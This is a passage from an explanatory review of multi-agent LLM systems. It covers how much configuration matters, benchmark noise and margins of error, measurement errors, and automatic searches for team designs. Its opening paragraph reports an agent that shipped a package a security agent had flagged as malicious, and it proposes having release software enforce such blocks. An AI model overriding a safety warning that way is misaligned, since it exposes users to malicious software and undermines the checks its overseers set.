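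Warnings also need to be enforced. In one of those runs, a security agent marked a software package as malicious and told the team to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. To prevent this, a builder can make the release software refuse any package that the security agent has blocked.

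## How much does performance depend on configuration, and how much of the difference is noise?

Performance depends heavily on the task and the models used, and a bad design can severely hurt it. Among reasonable designs that use the same models, the differences are often only a few percentage points, which chance alone can produce in a test of 20 to 100 tasks. Some published differences came from measurement errors.

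### The claim that design matters a great deal

*Learning to Evolve* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) states that a team's performance is "highly sensitive" to its members, collaboration structure and communication protocol, and to each agent's persona and proactivity. The paper makes this claim in a review of earlier work, without a figure, and cites *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* (2024), which takes a social psychology view, and *Creativity in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a survey.

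The experiments by He and colleagues don't test the claim, because their software rewrites a system's instructions, tool descriptions and links together. We therefore can't tell from the results how much a persona or a protocol matters by itself. On one of their two benchmarks, the system was a single agent, which has no team structure to vary. Rewriting raised its success rate with GPT-4.1 from 31.0 to 38.8 per cent on 146 tasks. On the other benchmark, the success rate of a system with a main agent and subagents rose from 73.8 to 81.6 per cent on 142 tasks.

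Judging such gains takes two measurements. One is the spread across configurations, meaning how much results differ when the design changes. The other is the spread across repeated runs of one unchanged design. If chance and design act independently, their variances add up:

observed variance = variance from design + variance from chance

Suppose ten designs, each run once, have success rates with a standard deviation of 6 points, and repeated runs of any one design have a standard deviation of 5. Design then accounts for a standard deviation of only √(36 − 25) ≈ 3.3 points. An experiment that runs each design once can't separate the effect of design from noise.

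### How far chance moves a success rate

If a system solves a share p of n randomly chosen tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is widest when p is 50 per cent. The table gives the margin for one system and for the difference between two systems tested on separate sets of tasks.

| Tasks per system | Margin for one system, points | Margin for a difference, points |
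|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 | ±31 |
| 50 | ±14 | ±20 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±14 |
| 150 | ±8 | ±11 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±4 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±2 |

By this standard, a gain of about eight points on 146 tasks could be luck, but He and colleagues found similar gains with two models on that benchmark, which makes luck less likely. A two-point gain on 100 tasks is almost no evidence of a real improvement.

Comparisons are more precise when both systems attempt the same tasks, because tasks that both solve or both fail no longer add noise. Suppose two systems attempt the same 1,000 tasks. The first solves 40 that the second fails, the second solves 20 that the first fails, and their results match on the rest. The difference is two points, and if neither system were better, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. If each system attempted a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the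 same two-point difference would be well within the margin of error.

A paired comparison can't show that a two-point gain on 100 tasks is more than noise. In the clearest case, one system solves every task the other solves and two more. But if two equally good systems differed on only two tasks, one of them would solve both half the time.

Repeating the runs reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but not the noise from which tasks the researchers happened to choose. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks 95 per cent of the time, another 40 tasks 5 per cent of the time and the remaining 20 half the time, its score varies between runs with a margin of about ±6 points. This is smaller than the ±10 in the table because most outcomes are nearly certain. Detecting a two-point difference between two such agents would take about 17 runs of each, and the result would hold only for those 100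 tasks.

Trying many designs and reporting only the best score tends to overstate how good that design is. Suppose ten designs can each solve half of all possible tasks, and researchers test each on its own random set of 100. The best of the ten will score about 58 per cent on average. If researchers test all ten on the same tasks, the bias is smaller but doesn't disappear.

### How much teams differed in the largest experiment

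In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the average effect of using a team was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 37.5 points. They also report a "95% CI" from −58.7 to +77.2 per cent. Its ends match the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the effects across the 24 combinations of benchmark and team structure, so it shows how much the effect varies between combinations rather than the uncertainty in the average, which is much smaller.

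Most of that spread comes from the task. The four structures gained 71 per cent on average on financial research and lost 50 per cent on crafting objects in Minecraft. These two benchmarks account for more than nine-tenths of the variance. On the other four, the standard deviation falls to about 11 points. The choice of structure still mattered within a benchmark. The best and worst teams differed by 24 points on finance and 31 on Minecraft, again in relative terms.

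Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, eight models attempted 20 tasks each, for a total of 160 attempts per structure on each benchmark. Even if those attempts were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two structures would be 10 to 11 percentage points. The largest losses against the single agent were 7.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.6 on Terminal-Bench. For one model on one of these benchmarks, Kim and colleagues give a margin of about ±20 points, close to the ±22 in the table above. The only exception to the 45 per cent rule in their check, GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified, depends on a single task out of 20.

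A paired analysis would be more precise because every structure was tested on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues have published the result of every attempt in their code repository, so other researchers can run this analysis.

### How well a formula predicts the results

If coordination drives performance, measuring it should make performance easier to predict. Kim and colleagues tested this with the regression behind their 45 per cent rule. They fitted versions of it to four-fifths of the 260 configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every configuration. They scored the predictions by cross-validated R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

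| What the formula includes | Parameters | R² on the data it was fitted to | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ability, number of tools, number of agents | 4 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| Also overhead, messages, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification | 10 | 0.428 | 0.363 |
| Also the single agent's success rate | 11 | 0.429 | 0.358 |
| Also interactions between these | 20 | 0.463 | 0.373 |

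The formula in the first row includes the number of agents but almost nothing about how they work together. Adding sixteen more parameters, including every coordination measure, raises the cross-validated score by 0.013, while the full formula's score varied across the five test portions with a standard deviation of 0.170. These figures don't support Kim and colleagues' description of the improvement as substantial.

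Of the four versions of the formula, the one with ten parameters has the best AIC (−243.2). AIC rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. The full formula has the worst AIC (−236.3), although the paper says it has the best.

The cross-validated R² rises to 0.413 if model ability is instead measured by each model's average success rate as a single agent on the same six benchmarks. That average includes some of the results the formula has to predict, and the formula still leaves nearly three-fifths of the variation unexplained. Some of that remainder is noise that no formula could predict, and some reflects features of tasks that the number of tools doesn't capture, such as whether the work divides into parts.

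The formula picked the best structure for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for random choice. But the fitting data included most of the other configurations that shared a benchmark and model with each held-out one. The formula did worse with three models that were not in the fitting data. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, scoring 56 per cent on web research. The hybrid team scored 39, 44 and 40 per cent and was never the best.

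Over the 15 combinations of new model and structure, the formula's predictions were off by 7.7 points on average. Guessing the average score of 42 per cent every time would have been off by only 4.6 points, though nobody could have known that average beforehand. The formula therefore can't replace a test on the actual task.

### Debate settings in 2023

The best early evidence that performance is sensitive to configuration comes from research on debate between agents. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with other methods on seven sets of questions, using GPT-3.5. The study varied the prompts, the number of agents and rounds, and whether agents received summaries. No method was best on every set.

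They then tested whether good settings carry over to new question sets by running each method with the settings that had worked best on other sets of the same type, medical or general. On medical questions, every method except one beat the average single agent. On general questions, single agents beat every method except two.

One sentence in an agent's instructions made the largest difference. In Multi-Persona, one agent answers, a second argues against it, and a judge decides. Smit and colleagues told the second agent to agree with the first a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical licensing questions, raising that percentage improved accuracy by about 15 per cent. With 90 per cent agreement, Multi-Persona went from the worst method to the best on the full set of 1,273 questions. The effect is too large to be chance, but it mostly shows how harmful the original instruction was. The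 method did best when the second agent rarely disagreed, which fits Almasoud's finding that a critic told to object made diagnoses much worse.

The same sentence had the opposite effect on CIAR, a set of arithmetic problems whose intuitive answers are wrong, where more disagreement helped. That is plausible, since an agent has to challenge the obvious answer, but CIAR has only 50 questions and a margin of error of about ±14 points. The instruction had little effect on ChatEval, another debate method. The best setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model.

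Smit and colleagues conclude that debate is more sensitive to its settings than other methods are, but they also report that single agents, repeated sampling with a vote, and a related method without debate varied the most. On a chess task with 1,000 games, the median single-agent setting scored 18 per cent and the best scored 27 per cent. With their best settings, all seven methods scored between 26 and 33 per cent. A builder who tunes a team but leaves the single agent with its first prompt can therefore mistake the benefit of tuning for the benefit of the team. All these results come from an old model, and newer models may depend less on the wording of a prompt.

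### One setting that mattered by 29 points, or by four

A more recent experiment shows that the same setting can matter a great deal in one team and hardly at all in another. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, present a system without an orchestrator, in which questions arrive at different agents and each agent either answers a question or forwards it. An agent i decides whether to forward a question to agent j by computing

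R = (Bᵢ − Bⱼ) + V(qⱼ − qᵢ)

B is the number of questions of that type an agent has waiting or in progress, and q is its success rate on such questions in a practice phase. V is a weight the designer chooses. An agent forwards the question to the neighbour with the highest R, if that R is above 1.

Suppose a weak agent with a 10 per cent success rate has four questions waiting, and a strong neighbour with a 70 per cent success rate has nine. With V = 0, only the queues count, so R is −5 and the weak agent answers. With V = 80, R is −5 + 80 × 0.6 = 43, so the question goes to the strong agent. If the success rates were 70 and 72 per cent, the same V would add only 1.6 to R.

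Huang and colleagues tested six values of V from 0 to 80 with a team of three copies of Qwen2.5-7B and a mixed team of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the mixed team's accuracy in per cent and, for both teams, the gap in points between accuracy at the best and worst values of V.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mixed team, V = 0 | Mixed team, V = 80 | Gap, mixed team | Gap, identical copies |
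|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 140 | 44.3 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 4.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 100 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 100 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The margins of error for a difference between two separate tests of these sizes are about ±11, ±13 and ±14 points. The mixed team's gains on MATH and BBH are clearly real, but its gain on MMLU-Pro might not be. The gaps for identical copies are too small to show that V matters, and the best value of V differed between benchmarks, as expected if the differences were noise. Huang and colleagues used a single random seed, so they did not measure how much results vary between runs.

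The effect on MATH is large because the three models differ widely in ability and V changes how often each one gives the final answer. Working alone, Qwen solved 66.4 per cent of the problems, Llama 52.9 and Mistral 6.4. With V = 0, each agent gave about a third of the final answers, so the team would be expected to score roughly the average of the three, about 41 per cent, and it scored 44. With V = 80, Qwen gave 138 of the 140 answers, and the mixed team scored 73.6 per cent, about the same as three copies of Qwen with the same weight (72.9).

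The weight V therefore determined which model did the work, and the team gained little from mixing models. Larger mixed teams show the same pattern. On MATH, raising V from 0 to 80 lifted a mixed team of five from 47.9 to 72.9 per cent and a mixed team of seven from 40.0 to 67.9 per cent. A team of seven copies of Qwen rose only from 70.7 to 72.1 per cent.

Other choices also have almost no effect when the model stays the same. *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which compared debate with voting on 23 small models, varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Drawing answers at several temperatures instead of one changed voting accuracy by less than half a point on average, over 92 combinations of model and task.

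### Do the results repeat?

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also offers a rare check on repeatability. The researchers repeated part of their experiment with a second random selection of questions, and the two sets of accuracies had a correlation of 0.978. This is limited evidence of repeatability because the models' accuracies when working alone ranged from about 30 to 92 per cent, a gap wide enough that strong models stayed ahead of weak ones on both sets of questions.

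A high correlation can still leave enough noise to affect comparisons between designs. For instance, if the accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.978 would imply noise of about 2.3 points in each, and many of the differences between debate and voting are no larger than that. In the repeat, voting still led mixed-model debate on average, but the individual tasks with significant differences changed. The evidence is therefore better for averages over many models than for claims about one model on one task.

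### When an interface miscounts the budget

Running more tasks doesn't remove errors that push every result in the same direction. One such error comes from the thinking budget that a builder sets through a company's interface. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives single agents and teams the same thinking budget, but Tran and Kiela found that Google treats the number as a guide for its Gemini models, not a strict limit.

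They compared the number of thinking tokens that Google's interface reported with the length of the thinking text it returned. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four-hop questions. The team is a chain of agents that each take one step.

| Budget, tokens | Single agent: tokens reported | Single agent: words of thinking | Team: tokens reported | Team: words of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
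| 100 | 90 | 124 | 84 | 469 |
| 1,000 | 637 | 248 | 599 | 505 |
| 10,000 | 1,687 | 251 | 1,681 | 684 |

The two systems used almost equal amounts of thinking at every budget according to the reported count, but the team's thinking text was two to four times as long. With a budget of 100 tokens, the team wrote 469 words, or roughly 670 tokens. The single agent's text stopped growing at about 250 words, even when its budget rose tenfold. A team calls the model several times, and each call can produce its own thinking, so the team can do more thinking on a nominally equal budget.

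Neither count is certain because the text may not contain all the reasoning, and Tran and Kiela report both. The reported counts can also differ between systems given the same budget. When the chain with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the single agent at a budget of 100 tokens, its reported count was more than three times as high. A reader who saw only the stated budget would credit the lead to the team's organisation.

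The same error probably makes teams look better than they are in other studies that set budgets through such an interface, unless those studies also check what the models produced. It can't explain every result, since the chain did worse than the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash at every budget above 100 tokens, despite the extra thinking.

### When a debate outgrows the context window

The other error made debate look worse than it was. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the text each debating agent had to read grew with every round. Some of the models write tens of thousands of thinking tokens in one turn, and the software initially gave them context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the transcript filled the window, an agent had no room left to write and returned an empty answer, which the scoring program marked as wrong.

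The problem affected five of the 23 models, some of them severely. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated, 93 to 100 per cent of their last-round answers were empty on three of the tasks. On the science questions of GPQA, the same model scored 24 per cent with a context window of 16,000 tokens and 82 per cent with one of 131,000.

These failures changed the main comparison between debate and a vote over the same number of separate answers.

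| Which runs the comparison includes | Debate minus vote, points |
|---|---|
| All runs, with the original windows | −1.84 |
| Without the affected runs | −0.30 |
| All runs, with the affected ones repeated at 131,000 tokens | −0.06 |

When the context window was large enough, debate and voting performed equally well on average. The study recommends a window at least as large as the number of agents, times the number of rounds, times the tokens each agent may write per turn. Three agents that debate for three rounds and write 4,000 tokens per turn need 36,000 tokens, which is more than a 32,000-token window can hold. The same debate with seven agents needs 84,000.

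If a builder's software has a small context window, the loss is real, because debate will fail in the same way when the software is used. The loss is an error only when a researcher running an experiment attributes it to the exchange of arguments. A limit on text can also favour debate, as the cap on reasoning did in the same study's first run on GPQA. Researchers can catch both problems by counting empty and truncated answers separately from wrong ones, for both the team and the method it is compared with.

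## Can a good configuration be found automatically?

Automatic search often improves on a builder's first configuration, and it can make a team much cheaper to run. However, the teams it finds rarely beat a single agent or a simple vote on the same budget. The search itself also costs money, which a builder recovers only if the system will answer many questions.

### A search over text and links

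He and colleagues state the problem as a search for the best setting of Θ, which stands for all the text that configures a system: the agents' instructions, the descriptions of their tools and the rules for who writes to whom. For a task q with correct answer a, the system A produces the output A(Θ, q), and R scores it. The best configuration has the highest expected score over the tasks that the builder cares about:

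Θ* = arg max E[R(A(Θ, q), a)]

The number of possible configurations is enormous. If each of the four agents in the merger team had only ten candidate prompts and five candidate models, there would be 50⁴, or 6.25 million, combinations. A builder could also switch the twelve possible one-way links between the agents on or off in 4,096 ways. Real prompts can be any text, and there is no formula for how to change a sentence to raise the score.

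Each trial is also slow and noisy. The system that He and colleagues tuned on GAIA, a benchmark of searches, files and calculations, took over an hour per task, so one pass through its 142 tasks takes about 158 hours of running time. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) measured how much luck inflates the best design's score on four sets of questions. In one version of the paper's search, the best designs averaged 60.0 per cent on the questions used to choose them and 55.9 per cent on new ones.

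The best-known early searches date from 2024. In ADAS, a language model writes the program for a new agent system, tests it, adds it to an archive and tries again. AFlow picks one of the best workflows so far, has a model change it, tests the result and records the score. G-Designer trains a neural network to choose the links between agents for each task.

An automatic search doesn't necessarily produce better designs when it can see its earlier ones. El and colleagues compared a designer that saw all its earlier designs, as in ADAS, with one that saw only the starting examples. On new questions, the designs scored 52.2 per cent with the full archive and 55.9 per cent without it. Showing the designer only the seven best designs gave 55.2 per cent.

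### One failure in TPGO

TPGO, a method He and colleagues published in April 2026, tries to learn from earlier edits more selectively. A language model first splits each agent's prompt into small units called nodes. A role node describes the agent's purpose, a logic node holds a rule or procedure, and a tool node explains a tool. Links record which nodes depend on which, so deleting the link to a tool takes that tool away from the agent. The method can therefore change one rule without rewriting the whole prompt.

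In the paper's example, an agent had to identify a football player from four clues. It correctly named Ollie Watkins, but it had checked only two clues, both about the current season, and had ignored the player's earlier record. TPGO handles such a run in five steps:

1. **Feedback.** A language model reads the record of the run and describes what went well or badly in general terms. Here it wrote that the agent "concluded the task without systematically verifying all specified constraints".
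2. **Grouping.** Software turns each criticism into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar ones, so that the next step addresses a recurring habit.
3. **Editing.** A model proposes a change to the graph, such as rewriting a node, adding a node or link, or removing a link. Here it added a node that tells the agent to list every constraint, check each one against evidence, and continue investigating or admit the gap if any remain unchecked.
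4. **Testing.** The system repeats the tasks that produced this group of failures and scores the edit by how many now succeed. It undoes edits that make these tasks go worse.
5. **Remembering.** It stores the problem, the edit and the score. When a similar problem comes up, the model that proposes edits sees the earlier ones that worked best, along with some that failed.

The new rule doesn't mention football, so it could help with any question that sets several conditions. He and colleagues don't report how much this edit alone changed the score.

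### What TPGO gained

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after each number of editing rounds. The single agent attempted MCP-Universe, which requires agents to use real online services, and MiroFlow, the system with subagents, attempted GAIA.

| Rounds | MCP-Universe, GPT-4.1 | MCP-Universe, DeepSeek-V3.2 | GAIA, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 34.8 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 70.6 |
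| 3 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 41.9 | 81.6 |

One round had little effect or made results worse, but all three systems gained 7 to 8 points after five rounds. The average time per GAIA task also fell from 4,014 to 1,765 seconds.

These gains may partly come from fitting the test tasks, because He and colleagues describe no separate set of tasks for the final score. On GAIA, the model that writes the feedback is also given the correct answers, although its instructions forbid it to repeat them. In a stricter test, the DeepSeek agent was tuned only on browser tasks. Its score on those tasks rose from 20.5 to 28.0 per cent, but its scores on the other three kinds of task rose by only 1.8 to 3.1 points. The 146 tasks are spread over four kinds, so each of those smaller gains is about one task.

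Simpler editing achieved much of the improvement on browser tasks. Rewriting whole prompts, without splitting them into nodes, raised the score to 25.1. Grouping the failures at random eliminated the gain, leaving a score of 20.0.

Memory seems to matter more over several rounds. With GPT-4.1, the full method raised the browser score from 26.4 to 33.7 per cent. Without memory, the score peaked at 30.0 per cent in the second round and fell to 14.6 per cent by the fourth. An edit can fix recent failures but break tasks that used to work, and testing only the failed tasks won't reveal this.

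He and colleagues report that a round of the search on GAIA takes 1,380 seconds and 19.9 million tokens. That time is shorter than the average for a single task, so it can't include rerunning the tasks, and the full search takes more resources than they report.

### When tuning prompts helps

Bai and Shi tested prompt tuning more widely, on nine tasks in reasoning, coding and calling software functions, again with the optimiser GEPA. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

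| Structure | Original prompts | Tuned prompts | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.9 | 54.1 | +4.2 |
| Independent, with a majority vote | 58.3 | 57.8 | −0.5 |
| Sequential | 58.4 | 58.9 | +0.5 |
| Centralised | 56.2 | 57.8 | +1.6 |
| Decentralised | 59.0 | 61.3 | +2.3 |

Tuning helped the single agent more than it helped any team. The tuned single agent still scored lower than every team, but the teams made several model calls per question. The independent team is a better baseline for the other teams because it also makes several calls but only votes over separate answers. Only the tuned decentralised team beat it by more than a point, and on coding tasks that team also chose the program that passed the most tests, using information that isn't available in a vote.

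In a version of the experiment that used popular agent frameworks, tuning helped most where each agent's job has a clear format or a test. The average gain was 4.3 points on function calls, 3.7 on coding and 1.3 on reasoning. The largest gain was by a sequential team, which rose from 60 to 84 per cent on function calls, and the largest loss was by an independent team, which fell from 76 to 60 on mathematics. The function-call scores change in steps of four points, which implies that the test had only 25 questions and that the 24-point gain is six more correct answers. A builder can avoid losses like the one in mathematics by comparing the old and new prompts on fresh tasks and keeping the old ones if they do better.

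Larger teams were harder to tune. Averaged over two benchmarks, the effect of tuning fell from +2.4 points with two agents to +0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. A likely reason is that GEPA rewrites prompts one at a time, and each rewritten prompt changes the messages that other agents receive.

### Tuning prompts and models together

The same problem arises when a builder changes an agent's model. Cai and colleagues therefore designed their system, UniMASO, to choose prompts and models together, which worked better in their tests than tuning the prompts first.

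UniMASO compares each new pair of prompt and model with the current one in three ways: by the agent's own output, by the output of the agents that receive its messages, and by the team's final answer. The weighted average of these comparisons, U, is 0.5 when neither version is better. If η is the new running cost divided by the old one, a candidate stays in the search when

U × η^(−λ) > 0.5

With the default λ of 0.2, a candidate with U = 0.6 is kept if it doubles the cost (0.6 × 2^(−0.2) = 0.52) but not if it triples it (0.48). Because good local changes can conflict with each other, another step adjusts the prompts and models of all the agents together. Without that step, the average score fell from 70.4 to 68.5 at about the same cost.

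Running cost did not fall steadily as λ increased, even though a higher λ penalises cost more heavily. It rose from 31 million weighted tokens at a λ of 0.2 to 49 million at 0.5, and was 47 million at 1.0. The default had the lowest cost and the highest score of the five values tested. Luck in the search probably affects how cheap the final team is, and if Cai and colleagues picked the default after seeing these results, the reported saving is too optimistic.

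The search used 206 million weighted tokens across five benchmarks, not counting the tokens used to run candidate teams. Running the finished teams once on all five test sets takes 155 million. The search is therefore worthwhile only for a team that will handle many more tasks than these test sets contain.

### Cutting the links between agents

Other methods leave the prompts alone and search for better links between agents. G-Designer creates a new set of links for each task, while AgentPrune removes links from an existing set. *HyperAgent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links agents in groups instead of pairs. For example, when the mathematician changes a formula in a team linked by pairs, the agent that checks the program may receive the change only through the programmer. In a group, both receive it at once. The method learns from whether the team's answers are right, with a penalty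 for using too many groups. On GSM8K, it scored 95.1 per cent and used 25 per cent fewer tokens.

In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026), Li, He and colleagues took a more causal approach. They cut one link, kept everything else fixed and ran the team again. If Q is the score with all links in place and Q₋ₑ is the score without link e, the link's contribution is Q − Q₋ₑ, or zero if cutting it helped.

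A single score is often too coarse, because the team may get the answer right both times. They therefore also run each version five times and measure how much the answers vary:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer. If all five runs give 595, H is 0. If cutting a link leaves three runs at 595 and two at 560, H rises to 0.67, which suggests the link was useful. After ranking the links this way on 40 practice inputs per benchmark, Li and colleagues train a small network to predict which links to keep, so new tasks don't need the repeated runs.

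The table shows average results on six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. The network was trained only on links generated by G-Designer and was applied unchanged to the other three methods.

| Source of the original links | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARG-Designer | 88.0 | 88.4 | −20.1% |
| OFA-MAS | 89.4 | 89.9 | −25.6% |
| AgentPrune | 89.5 | 90.1 | −24.9% |
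| G-Designer | 89.6 | 90.7 | −25.1% |

The token saving is a stronger result than the accuracy gain, because token use fell in all 24 combinations of method and benchmark, while accuracy rose in only 16. The best of these teams scored about two points higher than a vote among one model's answers, which scored 88.8 per cent, but their budgets were not matched.

Cutting one link at a time can also mislead. If two links carry the same fact, cutting either one alone doesn't hurt the team's performance, so both look useless, but cutting both loses the fact. Spare links also protected teams when Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged their messages. Li and colleagues tested teams whose messages all arrived, so their method could not detect this benefit.

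### What the better designs have in common

If good designs share features, builders could reuse those features and skip much of the search. Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, looked for such features by keeping every working design from 1,701 AFlow searches, not just the best ones. This gave them 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku, whose solutions software can check exactly. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano and had no tools.

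Cadet and colleagues found patterns in some of the searches and checked them on others. The table gives the median difference in score in the searches used for checking.

| Feature of the workflow | Difference, points |
|---|---|
| Starts with separate solvers whose answers one agent merges | −4.5 |
| Agents take turns adding to a shared document | +13.5 |
| Longer prompts than usual for that puzzle | +11.8 |

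These comparisons are between designs that the search happened to produce, so they don't prove that the features caused the differences. For instance, later designs may have both longer prompts and other improvements. The shared document also cost about twice as much to run as a debate ($0.25 against $0.13 on average), so part of its lead may come from extra computation. Its lead agrees with Dochkina's finding that agents work best when they can read everything earlier agents have finished. A single agent that keeps the whole task in one context has the same advantage.

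### Reusing a design on other tasks and models

Designs seem to carry over best when the new task resembles the old one. In *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that searches within one field tend to produce a few similar structures. They turned these into general guidance that also worked on four new benchmarks and on three models other than the one used in the search. When they replaced the names of all the steps with random strings, more than 93 per cent of the performance remained, so most of what carried over was the structure.

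Prompts seem more task-specific. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports that prompts tuned with Qwen3-8B also helped models from other companies, but mostly only on the task they were tuned for. UniMASO's teams transferred better between two similar sets of mathematics problems, scoring within about a point of teams tuned on the target set.

A design can also be too demanding for the model that runs it. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a system in which a 9-billion-parameter model designed workflows for a 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.6 per cent, compared with 32.1 when the smaller model did both jobs. *FlowSteer* (2026) avoids this problem by rebuilding the workflow with feedback from the model that will run it. A designer trained with one model and then frozen improved results for six others, and weaker models gained more. A builder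 who moves to a much stronger model should therefore expect the old design to help less, and should test the new model alone first.

### Searched teams against one agent

The study *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested whether an automatically designed team needs separate agents. One copy of GPT-4o mini played every role in turn within a single conversation. OneFlow, the study's own search method, adds a second model that reviews each design to make it cheaper. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks and the total cost of running them.

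| System | Average score, % | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over five answers | 73.1 | $4.92 |
| AFlow design, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow design, one agent in all roles | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow design, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow design, one agent in all roles | 79.4 | $1.71 |

A single agent did about as well as the team that the search designed, so the benefit came from the sequence of steps and prompts, which a single agent can also follow. Part of the saving from using one agent is an estimate, which assumes that the agent can reread its own conversation without added cost. Voting over five answers looks weaker than it should because the study set the temperature to zero, which makes the answers nearly identical.

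*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) compared six automatic methods, including ADAS and AFlow, with a vote over five answers. The tasks were hard mathematics, graduate-level science, software repair and web research, and the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vote usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost when the search for a design was included. The main exception was hard mathematics, where teams clearly helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the designs gave agents overlapping roles, and some were little more than a vote.

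Cai and colleagues offer the best evidence for a searched team at equal running cost, since their mixed team led a tuned single agent by about two points. That comparison leaves out the cost of the search, which El and colleagues include. They ask how many questions a system must answer before a new design lowers the cost of each correct answer. If the design costs C₀ to find, each question costs c to run and a share p of the answers are right, the cost per correct answer after n questions is

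(C₀ + nc)/(np)

Suppose an existing agent costs one cent per question and is right 60 per cent of the time. A $50 search finds a design that is right 66 per cent of the time at the same running cost. After 50,000 questions, the new design's cost per correct answer, including the search, falls to that of the existing agent, and the search breaks even. If the new design costs 12 per cent more to run, the search never breaks even, because the number of correct answers rises by only 10 per cent. In El and colleagues' experiments, the best designs broke even after about 15,000 questions on two of the four question sets and never did on the other two.
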